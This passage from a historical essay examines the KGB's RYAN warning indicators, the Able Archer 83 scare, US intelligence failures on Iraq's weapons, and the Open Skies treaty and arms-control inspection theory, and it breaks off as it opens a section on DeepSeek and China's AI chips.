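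Real events were worse than this, because one crisis could produce many signs at once. In the autumn of 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, a bomb destroyed the US Marine barracks in Beirut, and the United States invaded Grenada. The invasion would have brought emergency meetings, late nights and cancelled engagements in Washington. The bombing gave American bases everywhere a reason to post more guards. Anger about the airliner could pass for the "anti-Soviet propaganda" on the KGB's list. None of these signs had anything to do with a nuclear strike, so an analyst who counted each one as separate confirmation would have badly overestimated the danger.

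Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, later recalled that foreign posts had to report alarming information even when they doubted it. Officers were doing their job when they passed on a rumour, and would be blamed for leaving it out if war came. Moscow's demand for warnings therefore increased the number of reports, which a reader at headquarters could mistake for evidence of a growing threat. Miles quotes the Board, which called this a "self-reinforcing cycle", but doubts that senior people in Moscow took the reports so seriously. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, thought RYAN a "burdensome waste of time".

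The KGB needed to know how often each sign appeared in peacetime and which signs would appear only before an attack. More officers and longer lists could not supply that knowledge, and without it, each new indicator mostly added another chance of error. Anyone drawing up indicators of a rival's progress in AI would face the same problem.

### A score for Soviet power

The KGB also tried to measure the danger by computer. In the late 1970s it told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that it could no longer judge the balance of power with the United States without a computer model. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the model began running in 1979 under the name VRYAN. It held 40,000 weighted pieces of military, political and economic data. About 200 KGB employees kept it up to date, and state planners supplied secret figures on the budget, the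 workforce and currency reserves.

The model set the combined power of the United States at a fixed value of 100 and measured the Soviet Union's power relative to it. Its designers thought their country would be safe from an American first strike at 60, but preferred 70. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. A partly censored passage in the review mentions a Soviet pre-emptive attack within weeks of the score falling below 40. But the Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made such a plan, and could not tell how much the model influenced the Politburo's thinking.

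The score measured only whether the United States would have an opportunity to attack. KGB analysts assumed that an America with decisive superiority might be tempted to attack, so they read a falling score as a rising threat. A slowdown in the Soviet economy could therefore bring the country closer to the danger line even if nothing had changed in Washington. The top leaders may still have found the number persuasive because, as the Board points out, almost all of them had trained as engineers.

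Miles describes a much less finished project. In 1983 RYAN belonged to a KGB research institute, and the Soviet and East German services were still arguing over which indicators to include. A month before Able Archer, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, Vladimir Kryuchkov, told the East Germans that the "central and fundamental decisions" had yet to be taken. This is hard to reconcile with a model that had been used to produce monthly reports for the Politburo for years. Perhaps the KGB had a working model of the overall balance but had not finished the system for combining its officers' sightings, which was the part that could have warned of an attack in a particular week.

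### The exercise

Able Archer was an annual exercise, mainly for headquarters staff, in which NATO practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In the 1983 scenario, Soviet forces invaded West Germany using chemical weapons, and NATO eventually responded with nuclear strikes. The White House kept President Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of the exercise to make clear that it was only a rehearsal.

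NATO substantially changed its procedures and message formats for the 1983 exercise, which ran from 2 to 11 November, according to a British report quoted by the National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington that publishes declassified documents. In earlier years the exercise had begun with NATO's forces already on simulated general alert. In 1983 the simulated alert rose in stages from normal readiness, so the messages would have looked to an eavesdropper more like the approach of a real war.

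The Soviet Union put its air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. It halted routine flying, which keeps more aircraft ready, and nearly a week later the Americans noticed fully armed MiG-23 fighters on air defence alert in East Germany. Soviet reconnaissance aircraft flew many more missions than in previous years, and Moscow told intelligence officers in the West to report any unusual military activity. In the most worrying claim, Leonard Perroots, then the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, wrote in a January 1989 memorandum that the alert in the Soviet 4th Air Army had "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Miles adds that some Soviet missile bases raised their readiness and held launch drills, but finds no general alert.

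American intelligence did not learn the full extent of the alert until two weeks after the exercise ended. The halt in flying had seemed normal because it fell during the holiday for the anniversary of the Russian Revolution. Perroots saw some of the signs at the time and advised against raising American readiness. The Board praised the officers in charge for doing nothing, but noted that they had acted "out of instinct, not informed guidance".

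In this case, the Americans' limited view of Soviet forces may well have helped to keep the peace. If they had seen the whole Soviet alert as it happened, they would have been under more pressure to match it, and Soviet officers might have taken a matching alert as proof that the exercise was a cover for an attack. In its reply to Perroots, the CIA acknowledged that another officer in his position might have recommended a precautionary alert, with "serious escalatory consequences". But the limited view also meant that NATO did not know it might need to reassure the Soviet Union.

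### How afraid were Soviet leaders?

In two 1984 estimates, American intelligence agencies dismissed the war scare as largely propaganda. They "believe[d] strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict. They reasoned that if Moscow had feared an attack, it would have alerted far more than a few air units. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found a flaw in this argument. The analysts had apparently assumed that any unit they had no information about had stayed at normal readiness. Finding nothing is good evidence only where coverage is good, as American analysts had learned from their search for Soviet missile sites in 1961.

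The CIA's director, William Casey, sent Reagan a different view in June 1984. His staff had listed Soviet actions other than statements. The Soviet Union had stopped lending the army to help with the harvest, kept conscripts in uniform for longer and converted tractor factories to make tanks. Casey pointed out that these measures were expensive and unpopular, which made the fear look more genuine. This is a sound test, since a government that is only pretending to be afraid has little reason to take such measures. But they would also suit a government preparing for years of hostility, so they are little help in judging whether anyone expected an attack in November 1983.

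Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, found it hard to believe that the Soviets could fear an American first strike, because he knew the idea was preposterous. Dean Acheson had made the same mistake about NATO in 1949.

After more than 75 interviews with American and British officials, the Board concluded that key Soviet leaders had genuinely believed the United States was seeking a superiority that might lead it to strike. The Board thought the United States might have unintentionally put relations "on a hair trigger". It also thought analysts had considered too narrow a question in the 1984 estimates, and should have weighed both how likely each explanation was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it.

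Miles thinks the near miss never happened. He worked largely from East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet records, and found no sign that Soviet leaders expected an attack or considered striking first. East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance. The Czechoslovak military gave Able Archer little more than a page in its report on that autumn's manoeuvres. The Politburo held an emergency meeting about the Korean airliner in September, but on 15 November, four days after the exercise, it discussed only domestic business. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, said later that the exercise never came to the Politburo's attention. Yuri Andropov ran the KGB when RYAN began and led the country by 1983. In 1981 he told the head of the East German security service that the United States was "preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war".

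Miles also traces much of the story of a near miss back to Gordievsky, who remembered a telegram from Moscow on 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases. Nobody has found the telegram. Nate Jones, who has published many of the American records, argues that they show the Kremlin did fear an imminent war. Miles replies that such records can show only what Americans believed about Soviet fears.

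This is a strong objection, but Miles's case has weak points too. The KGB's archives remain closed, and many of his witnesses were former Soviet officials who might not want to admit to panic. One of his best arguments is that the alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise reached the use of nuclear weapons, when a frightened government would have stayed on guard. That argument depends on the exact timing, and elsewhere he says the nuclear phase started on 7 November. A confidential article from February 1984 in the Soviet General Staff's journal, quoted by the National Security Archive, also counts against his case. It complained that NATO's 1983 exercises had been hard to tell apart from real preparations for a large attack.

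The most useful missing evidence is the order that put the 4th Air Army on alert. It might show who gave the order, what reason they gave, and whether crews loaded nuclear weapons. Soviet records from the same week in 1981 and 1982 would show whether such alerts were a holiday routine. Gordievsky's telegram, if it exists, would show whether Moscow was passing on a rumour or giving a warning. Notes from Andropov's sickroom would also matter, because he was too ill to attend the Politburo and made policy there. Some of the American evidence has become harder to check, because by November 2025 the State Department had deleted 15 pages on the exercise, including Perroots's memorandum, from its official history.

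On present evidence, Miles is probably right that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack that week. The Board is more convincing about the longer-lasting Soviet fear of an attack, and about the danger of local alerts that neither government fully understood. Both accounts could be true if air commanders in Poland took precautions that the Politburo never discussed.

Soviet intelligence also had much better sources than observations of car parks and blood banks. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy inside NATO headquarters, reported during the exercise that nothing suggested preparations for war. Soviet listeners monitored an hourly test signal on the network NATO would use to release nuclear weapons, and a General Staff officer later said they believed they would recognise a real order. If Moscow stayed calm in November 1983, it was probably in large part because of these two sources.

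## Iraq's missing weapons, 1998 to 2003

Soviet intelligence kept good sources inside NATO through the autumn of 1983, but the United States lost its best source on Iraq in December 1998, when United Nations weapons inspectors left after more than seven years. In March 2003 the United States led an invasion to remove Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, then found that Iraq had destroyed nearly all of them in 1991.

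The inspections began after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear programme and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres, and kept economic sanctions in place to enforce the order. A new UN body, UNSCOM, handled the chemical and biological weapons and the missiles, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled the nuclear programme.

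In November 1990, American analysts thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s, because they had detected no coordinated programme. They soon learned that Iraq had a large one and was much closer to a bomb than they had believed. This surprise influenced American analysis of Iraq from then on, according to the *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) by a presidential commission on American intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, usually called the Robb-Silberman Commission after its chairmen.

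### Four years without inspectors

Iraq ended its cooperation with UNSCOM, the UN weapons inspection commission, in stages during 1998. *Regime Strategic Intent*, a chapter of the 2004 report by the American weapons inspector Charles Duelfer, describes the final break. On 15 December UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq's conduct had prevented any progress, and the inspectors withdrew the same day. American and British forces began four days of bombing the next morning. Iraq then announced that UNSCOM could never return.

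American estimates did not change at once. In 1999 analysts wrote that Iraq now had more opportunity for secret nuclear work, but they had no specific evidence of any. In December 2000 they still thought Iraq had taken no major steps. But after 1998 the CIA had no source of its own in Iraq reporting on these weapons programmes, and a senior policymaker told the Robb-Silberman commission that the agencies had been "running on fumes".

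The United States relied partly on second-hand reports. Almost all US information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one defector, code-named Curveball, who was handled by German intelligence and had made the story up. The Pentagon's human intelligence service passed on his reports but thought that checking them was the analysts' job. Some CIA officers doubted him, but their doubts never reached Colin Powell, the secretary of state, who described the laboratories to the Security Council in February 2003.

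Satellite coverage of suspected Iraqi weapons sites more than doubled from 2001 to 2002, which also misled the analysts. They did not know how much coverage had increased, so when they saw more activity in the pictures, they thought the Iraqis were doing more. They took some of the traffic for movements of chemical munitions, but it was probably ordinary maintenance and supply work.

### The estimate and the tubes

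In September 2002, while Congress was debating war, several senators asked US intelligence agencies for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The agencies had never written one devoted to that subject, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of a later Senate report. In the declassified *Key Judgments* (2002), they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, including probably 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agents. Most of them thought it was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a nuclear weapon by the end of the decade. They admitted that they lacked "specific information on many key aspects" of these programmes, but they treated the gaps as a reason to think the threat was larger than it looked, judging that they were "seeing only a portion" of Iraq's efforts.

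The nuclear judgment depended mainly on aluminium tubes. In 2001 the United States learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of them, and obtained samples from a shipment seized on its way there. The CIA believed the tubes were rotors for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely to be casings for an artillery rocket, the Nasser 81. The Robb-Silberman commission later reviewed the evidence.

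| Evidence | How the CIA or its allies read it | What they missed or played down |
|---|---|---|
| High-strength alloy | Suggests centrifuges | Iraq had declared the same alloy for its rockets in 1996 |
| Thick walls | Wrong for a rocket | Exactly the thickness of the Nasser 81 |
| Very precise specifications | Excessive for a rocket | Less precise than those of Iraq's earlier centrifuges |
| Price of up to $17.50 each | Shows a high priority | An American firm quoted $19.27 for a less precise tube |
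| Iraq's statement that they were for rockets | A cover story | It was true |

All the agencies agreed that the tubes could work in a centrifuge, and many analysts treated this as evidence that Iraq intended to use them that way. But Iraq needed tubes of exactly this size for its rockets whether or not it wanted a bomb, so the purchase was weak evidence of a secret programme. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, which proved nothing either way, but some analysts counted this as a sign of guilt.

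The CIA could easily have tested its theory that the tubes were for centrifuges. The Nasser 81 was probably a copy of an Italian rocket, the Medusa, and one officer suggested getting the Medusa's specifications. The agency refused in September 2002, saying it already knew what the tubes were for.

After the invasion, Iraqi engineers gave a more ordinary explanation for the precise specifications. Their rockets were inaccurate, their minister wanted quick results, and they tightened the specifications partly to look as if they were solving the problem. Outsiders would have had little chance of guessing this.

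Only the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Department of Energy was right about the aluminium tubes but accepted the larger claim on even weaker evidence, such as reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. Much of that reporting rested on forged documents.

### Why Iraq could not prove its case

Iraq's denials in 2002 were largely true, but it had lied many times before. In 1991 it declared only part of its arsenal. When inspections proved more thorough than Saddam Hussein had expected, he ordered his son-in-law, Husayn Kamil, to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons in secret. Iraq failed to document the destruction, so it could not later show what had become of the weapons. One of Saddam's advisers told Duelfer's team that this decision had hurt Iraq as much as the invasion of Kuwait.

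In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) describes how both new admissions and continued denial made the UN less likely to lift sanctions. In July 1995, for example, Iraq admitted producing biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. After Husayn Kamil defected to Jordan the next month, Iraq had to withdraw that declaration and admit to a larger programme. The new declaration was more accurate, but it gave inspectors good reason to distrust the next one.

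Saddam ordered his officials in August 1995 to cooperate fully, but they still behaved as if they had something to hide, according to a summary of a talk by Braut-Hegghammer at the Belfer Center. Their incentives help to explain this. In July 1998 inspectors at air force headquarters found a record of the chemical munitions Iraq had used in its war with Iran in the 1980s. Iraqi officials took it back because they feared that Iran would use it to claim compensation, and a court then jailed the brigadier who had failed to hide it. Saddam's security service also hid war plans, staff lists and papers about his family. The UN had banned none of these, but to inspectors waiting at the gate, hiding them would have looked much like hiding weapons.

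Saddam regarded Iran as Iraq's main enemy and believed that chemical weapons had saved Iraq in their earlier war. According to RFE/RL, Duelfer told the Senate that Saddam had been deliberately ambiguous about his weapons, mainly to deter Iran, and that many senior Iraqi officers were unsure until late 2002 whether Iraq had any. Before the 2003 invasion, one source told American intelligence that Iraq would never admit to having no such weapons because doing so would be suicide in the Middle East.

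This explanation is easy to overstate. Iraq repeatedly and publicly denied having the weapons, which fits poorly with a bluff, and its leaders did not think an Iranian attack was imminent. Fear of Iran probably made Saddam more reluctant to accept a complete and humiliating disclosure, but he would have been caught in the dilemma Braut-Hegghammer describes even without that fear.

Duelfer concluded that Saddam did want to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended, and Iraq was already repairing equipment for missiles that could exceed the permitted range. During the 1998 bombing, Saddam signed a secret resolution cancelling Iraq's acceptance of every UN demand since the Gulf War. Only three copies existed, and the two officials who described it knew of no action that followed. If the CIA had stolen a copy, it would have had a genuine document that seemed to confirm its worst fears.

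### The inspectors return

Saddam agreed in September 2002 to readmit inspectors, and they resumed work on 27 November. Over the next sixteen weeks UNMOVIC, the successor to UNSCOM, carried out more than 700 inspections under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. It found some empty chemical warheads and a missile, the Al Samoud 2, that exceeded the permitted range. Iraq had destroyed about 70 of these missiles by the time the inspectors left. The inspectors found no stockpiles and no mobile biological weapons laboratories.

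The nuclear findings were clearer. The IAEA concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. On 7 March 2003 its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had seen no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme, and that the documents about uranium from Niger were fakes. Blix said the remaining disarmament work would take months.

Vice President Dick Cheney, who had warned in August 2002 that inspections might bring false comfort, now said that ElBaradei was wrong and that the IAEA had missed Iraqi programmes before. That was fair about the years before 1991, but much less so about the years afterwards, when the agency had uncovered and helped to dismantle Iraq's nuclear programme. Blix had also given the sceptics some support in January, when he said that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament. Iraq's 12,000-page declaration the previous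 December had done little to account for the missing weapons.

The CIA told policymakers that it had so little information partly because Iraq was good at hiding things. Anyone who accepted this would treat a find as proof of the case against Iraq and take an empty building to mean only that the Iraqis had moved the evidence. Duelfer thought Iraq's decision to let the inspectors back in deserved more weight. He called it a "key indicator" that Iraq had no large stockpiles, PBS (2004) reported.

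Duelfer's own search shows how much certainty Washington was asking for. His Iraq Survey Group could search an occupied country freely and question its captured leaders. After the group had worked from June 2003 to September 2004, he still allowed for a small possibility that some weapons remained, according to Britain's Iraq Inquiry. Blix's inspectors had less than four months and had to deal with a government still in power.

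### Error, politics and the fear of a hidden programme

The Robb-Silberman commission blamed poor collection and analysis. It found that analysts had started from a reasonable guess that Iraq still had weapons and had gradually come to demand proof that it had none. Jervis argues in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would not have reversed their conclusion. This seems right for chemical and biological weapons but is less convincing for the nuclear programme, because the State Department's analysts had the same evidence and found it inadequate.

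The commission found no sign that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. The dispute over the tubes supports that finding, since the CIA had taken its position before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and well before the push for war. But the commission had no authority to examine how policymakers used the intelligence, as its co-chairman Laurence Silberman acknowledged in The Vindicator's *Intelligence Report*. Politics probably had more effect on that use. *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), the CIA's public version of the estimate, stated as fact what the classified text had introduced with "We judge". British minutes from July 2002 record the head of MI6 saying, after a visit to Washington, that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy".

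Yale political scientists Debs and Monteiro argue that the war could have happened even if the leaders on both sides were rational. In their model, a weaker state decides whether to build a weapon that would shift the balance of power. If its rival is certain to notice, the threat of attack deters the weaker state and there is no war. If the rival might miss the programme, the weaker state may be tempted to build in secret, and it cannot convince the rival that it has not. The rival may then attack without good evidence of a programme.

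In a simplified example with invented numbers, the weaker state gains 10 from having the weapon, loses 1 by running the programme and loses 10 if attacked. The stronger state attacks every programme it detects. If it detects 45% of them, the weaker state gains nothing on average by building (5.5 − 4.5 − 1 = 0), so the stronger state can safely wait for evidence. At 40%, the weaker state gains by building if the stronger state always waits. The only stable outcome is then that the weaker state occasionally builds and the stronger one attacks half the time when it has seen nothing. At 20% detection, it attacks five times out of six when it has seen nothing. If missing a real programme is 20 times as harmful as a mistaken attack, about 95% of these attacks without evidence hit a state that has no programme.

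In Debs and Monteiro's account, the attacks of September 2001 made American leaders much more afraid of missing a threat, and Iraq looked easy to defeat. North Korea had a real nuclear programme, but it could have done terrible damage with conventional weapons, so the United States did not attack it.

The return of the inspectors is a problem for this theory, because it improved the chance of detecting a nuclear programme and so should have made war less likely. Debs and Monteiro call the inspection results ambiguous, but the nuclear results were fairly clear by March 2003. A better defence of the theory is that inspections might have ended again, leaving Saddam free to build later. This is Fearon's commitment problem. Duelfer's findings about Saddam's intentions make the worry reasonable, and no inspection in 2003, however thorough, could have fully resolved it.

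Historians disagree about whether weapons were the main motive for the invasion. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides them into a "security school", which says weapons were, and a "hegemony school", which says the United States mainly wanted to preserve and extend its dominance. If the hegemony school is right, better information would have weakened the public case for war without removing the main reason for it.

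The loss of access in 1998 probably made the false belief possible, because continued inspections would have given analysts firmer evidence than Curveball and the aluminum tubes. But the United States had known nearly as little for almost three years before September 2001 and had not invaded. By the time it had more information, it had sent an army to the Gulf and had not agreed with the inspectors on what Iraq would have to show to avoid war. Britain proposed six tests on 12 March 2003, eight days before the invasion.

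## Open Skies and the cost of being observed

A government can have reasons to keep observers out even when it has broken no promise. At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments" and let each other's aircraft photograph whatever they chose (State Department, *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference*). A week later, he told his advisers that the proposal was meant to end the possibility of a massive surprise attack (State Department, *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council*, 1955).

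Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador to Moscow, described Khrushchev's reaction that evening as "100 percent negative" in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet* (1955). Khrushchev said the flights would only help the two intelligence services confirm the scraps of information they already had, and would leave both arsenals as large as before. Eisenhower told Marshal Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, that Zhukov would have paid a great many rubles during the war for good aerial photographs of the enemy. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed, but said this was true only in wartime. Eisenhower answered that in peacetime such pictures would reassure both sides. All three had a point, since photographs that reassure a nervous government will also help a hostile one choose its targets.

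Both countries would have accepted the same flights, but Washington would have gained more, because American forces were already much easier to observe than Soviet ones. For illustration, suppose Moscow knew the location of 80% of important American military sites and Washington knew 20% of the Soviet ones. If overflights raised both figures to 95%, Washington would gain 75 percentage points and Moscow 15. Moscow thought the United States had more to gain, according to *The Open Skies Treaty*, a Congressional Research Service briefing. Overflights would also have exposed the real size of the Soviet bomber force, which Washington was then overestimating.

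Khrushchev suspected that Open Skies was a propaganda stunt. Eisenhower told his advisers that he had looked Khrushchev in the eye and said, "Take me up on my proposal." In October the United States offered to open its overseas bases to inspection as well, according to an Eisenhower Library chronology published by ICAAD, but Moscow did not accept. Some Americans also disliked the idea of being observed. Senator William Knowland imagined hundreds of Soviet planes dropping nuclear bombs during their "peaceful" flights.

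### Enough access to reassure, but not enough to endanger

Coe and Vaynman (2019) build a general theory on this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. An arms agreement must therefore give inspectors enough access to catch cheating, but not so much that their state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

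In their model, one state promises not to arm and the other watches. Cheating costs the first state *k*. It succeeds in any given period with probability λ, and success is worth *G*. The agreement saves the two states *S* between them, the cost of the arms race or war they would otherwise face, and the watching state can use up to that amount to reward compliance. The cheating state loses the reward if it succeeds, because its new weapons become obvious. It also loses the reward if it fails and the other side detects the attempt, which happens with probability τ. Leaving out a discount for delay, an agreement can deter cheating only if

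[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k*

With invented values of 20 for *S*, 100 for *G* and 1 for *k*, the watching state must detect at least 39% of failed attempts if a secret programme has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, and about 94% if the chance is 20%. The watching state must therefore monitor a rival much more closely if that rival can arm quickly.

More access also improves the watching state's prospects in a war or an arms race. If that state would be better off breaking the agreement once it had more access than 60% detection requires, the other state would refuse to open up beyond that point. In the slower case above, any level of access that gives between 39% and 60% detection would support an agreement, but in the faster case no level would. Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however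 strong the temptation to cheat.

The model allows for missed violations but not for false alarms. According to the paper, a modest rate of false alarms would not change the main results, but a high rate would make agreement harder because a state that had complied might be punished for cheating. This omission is a serious limit wherever innocent and forbidden activities look alike.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships without any inspections. Shipyards took years to build a battleship, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors, and Britain refused to admit them. The Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had fallen, which the First Lord called the "bareness of the cupboard". Part of the worry was that France, a friendly power,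 might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

In 1963 the superpowers failed to agree on inspections for a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have had to visit the site. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, as Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative*. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

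The best evidence for the theory comes from the 1987 treaty that eliminated land-based intermediate-range missiles. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere, at any time, then realized it could not accept them on its own soil. In the second round it proposed stationing inspectors at a single missile factory, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Soviet political leaders meanwhile concluded that their generals opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The missiles were much the same in both rounds, but the second plan exposed fewer secrets, and both governments accepted it.

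The Soviet leadership also changed between the rounds, so less intrusive inspections may not be the only reason for the success. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that political upheaval at home can make arms control possible, according to a summary by the New Books Network.

Coe and Vaynman also apply their argument to Iraq. Iraqi officials obstructed inspections mostly at Saddam's palaces and at the offices of the security service that protected him. His fear of inspectors was reasonable, because the United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman reject the view that he stayed ambiguous about his weapons to deter Iran, and claim that without the danger to his regime he would have accepted full inspections and avoided the war. Their case against the Iran explanation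 is persuasive, but their claim about the war is much less so, because the inspectors did return in 2002 and the United States invaded anyway.

### Why some technologies are harder to inspect

The danger of inspection depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) sorts weapons technologies by how easily an observer can tell their military uses from their civilian ones, and by how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use them. A state needs a closer look to detect cheating when the uses look alike, but a close look reveals more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

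| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or limited inspections |
| **Military and civilian versions look alike** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

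Civilian and military nuclear plants can be hard to tell apart, but they are usually separate from other industries and forces, so an inspector learns little about anything else. Drone production is much harder to inspect without exposing other information. An inspector who visits a civilian factory to check that it makes no armed drones could learn how many military drones it could produce in wartime, where to bomb it and how its best commercial products work.

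Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 military technologies and found that the pattern of agreements largely fits their theory. But the evidence for the easiest category is thin, because it contains only long-range rockets after 1970 and space technology before 1970. Space technology moved from the easiest category to the hardest as satellites acquired more uses and became harder to tell from weapons. Daley puts the large computing clusters that train AI somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology.

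### A treaty for equal observation

President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's idea in May 1989. By then both superpowers had reconnaissance satellites, so aircraft would reveal much less new information than in 1955, which probably made the idea easier for Moscow to accept. Members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Open Skies in March 1992, and it came into force in January 2002.

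The treaty gave any two members the right to make the same number of flights over each other. Its text, published as the Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002), also barred members from making more flights in total than they agreed to receive, or from using more than about half of their quota on one country. The United States had an annual quota of 42 flights, as did Russia and Belarus together. Smaller countries had smaller quotas, such as two for Portugal and twelve for Ukraine, according to an annex published by the Federation of American Scientists.

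A visiting team could plan a route over any point in the host country. The host could request changes for safety reasons but could not put any area off limits. The host had at least 72 hours' notice before the team arrived, and the Congressional Research Service (2017) notes that this gave it time to suspend sensitive activities.

The treaty also limited what the aircraft could record. Cameras could show detail no finer than 30 centimetres, infrared scanners 50 centimetres and radar three metres. Every sensor had to be on sale to all members, so a rich country could not bring a better one. The treaty banned equipment for intercepting signals, and the aircraft could not circle over a single point. On the way to and from the agreed route, the sensors had covers that stopped them from working and that the crew could not open from inside the aircraft.

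Observers from both countries flew together. The host put monitors on board if the visitors brought their own aircraft, and the visitors sent people to watch the sensors if the host insisted on supplying it. The host received a copy of everything the sensors recorded, and any other member could buy one, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*. Each government therefore knew exactly what the others had learned about it from the flights, which it could never know with spy satellites.

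These restrictions were acceptable because the treaty itself banned no weapons and its members mainly wanted to see whether a neighbour was massing troops or equipment, which is hard to conceal in three days. The same restrictions would have been too generous to the host if the aim had been to catch a secret weapons programme.

### Disputes and departures

Treaty members had made more than 1,500 flights by 2020, according to Davis's *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. The members argued about the rules throughout.

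One dispute was over a rule that kept flights at least ten kilometres from the border of any country outside the treaty. After its 2008 war with Georgia, Russia recognized the breakaway regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent states, and from 2010 it used this rule to block flights along its border with them. Georgia, which regards both regions as its own, banned Russian flights in 2012. The dispute prevented members from agreeing on quotas for 2018, so no regular flights took place that year.

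In 2014 Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily militarized territory between Poland and Lithuania, to a total of 500 kilometres, saying that a Polish flight had endangered civil aviation. The United States responded in 2017 by restricting Russian flights over Hawaii, among other measures, and Russia then reduced the number of airfields that American crews could use. In 2019 Russia refused to let an American and Canadian team fly over a military exercise, again citing safety. This was probably the most damaging refusal, because reassuring outsiders about large exercises was one of the flights' most valuable uses.

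In 2018, years after the first restrictions, the State Department first formally accused Russia of violating the treaty. The United States announced in May 2020 that it would leave, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 November. The Moscow Times' *What Is the Open Skies Treaty and Why Is US Quitting* (2025) quotes Secretary of State Mike Pompeo as saying that Moscow "appears to use" the images to help target critical infrastructure in America and Europe with precision weapons. This is the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe, but Pompeo offered little public evidence for it. Russia also had satellites, and the treaty's cameras were no better than commercial ones.

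Critics of the treaty were largely right that satellites had made it obsolete for the United States, since satellites often took pictures as good or better. The argument applied much less to American allies, most of which had few satellites or none. King argues in *Storm Clouds Gather Over Open Skies Treaty* that the two largest members needed the flights less than most of the others. Satellites follow predictable orbits and their cameras cannot see through cloud, while an aircraft can choose its route and sometimes fly below the weather. The flights also gave smaller countries their own evidence, so they did not have to rely on Washington's account of what Russia was doing. Ten NATO members and two partner countries publicly regretted the American decision to withdraw, although they shared its concerns about Russian compliance.

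The US withdrawal made observation unequal again, and each side thought the other would benefit. A group of retired European commanders and defence ministers warned in May 2020 that Russia could still watch American forces in Europe, while the United States could no longer fly over Russia. Russia feared that America's allies would keep photographing its territory and pass the images to the United States, which Russian aircraft could no longer fly over. It demanded binding promises that the remaining members would share images only with each other and allow flights over American bases on their territory. Sixteen European countries rejected the ultimatum on 30 December 2020 but offered to keep talking.

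Russia announced two weeks later that it would leave too. The Congressional Research Service (2021) reports that President Putin signed the withdrawal law on 7 June 2021. Russia's membership ended that December. As a candidate, Joe Biden had condemned the American withdrawal, but his administration did not rejoin the treaty. It had retired the two American observation aircraft before Putin signed.

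## DeepSeek and the count of China's chips

No agreement like the Treaty on Open Skies lets the United States look inside Chinese data centres, so American officials judge China's AI from open sources, satellites and spies. In January 2025 the Hangzhou company DeepSeek surprised most of these officials.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, the day of President Trump's second inauguration. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek claimed that it beat OpenAI's o1 on several tests. A week later, shares in the American chipmaker Nvidia fell 18%, cutting its market value by $589 billion, according to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. Investors had assumed that the best AI needed enormous numbers of Nvidia's chips, but DeepSeek seemed to have built R1 with very few.

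### What the $5.6 million covered

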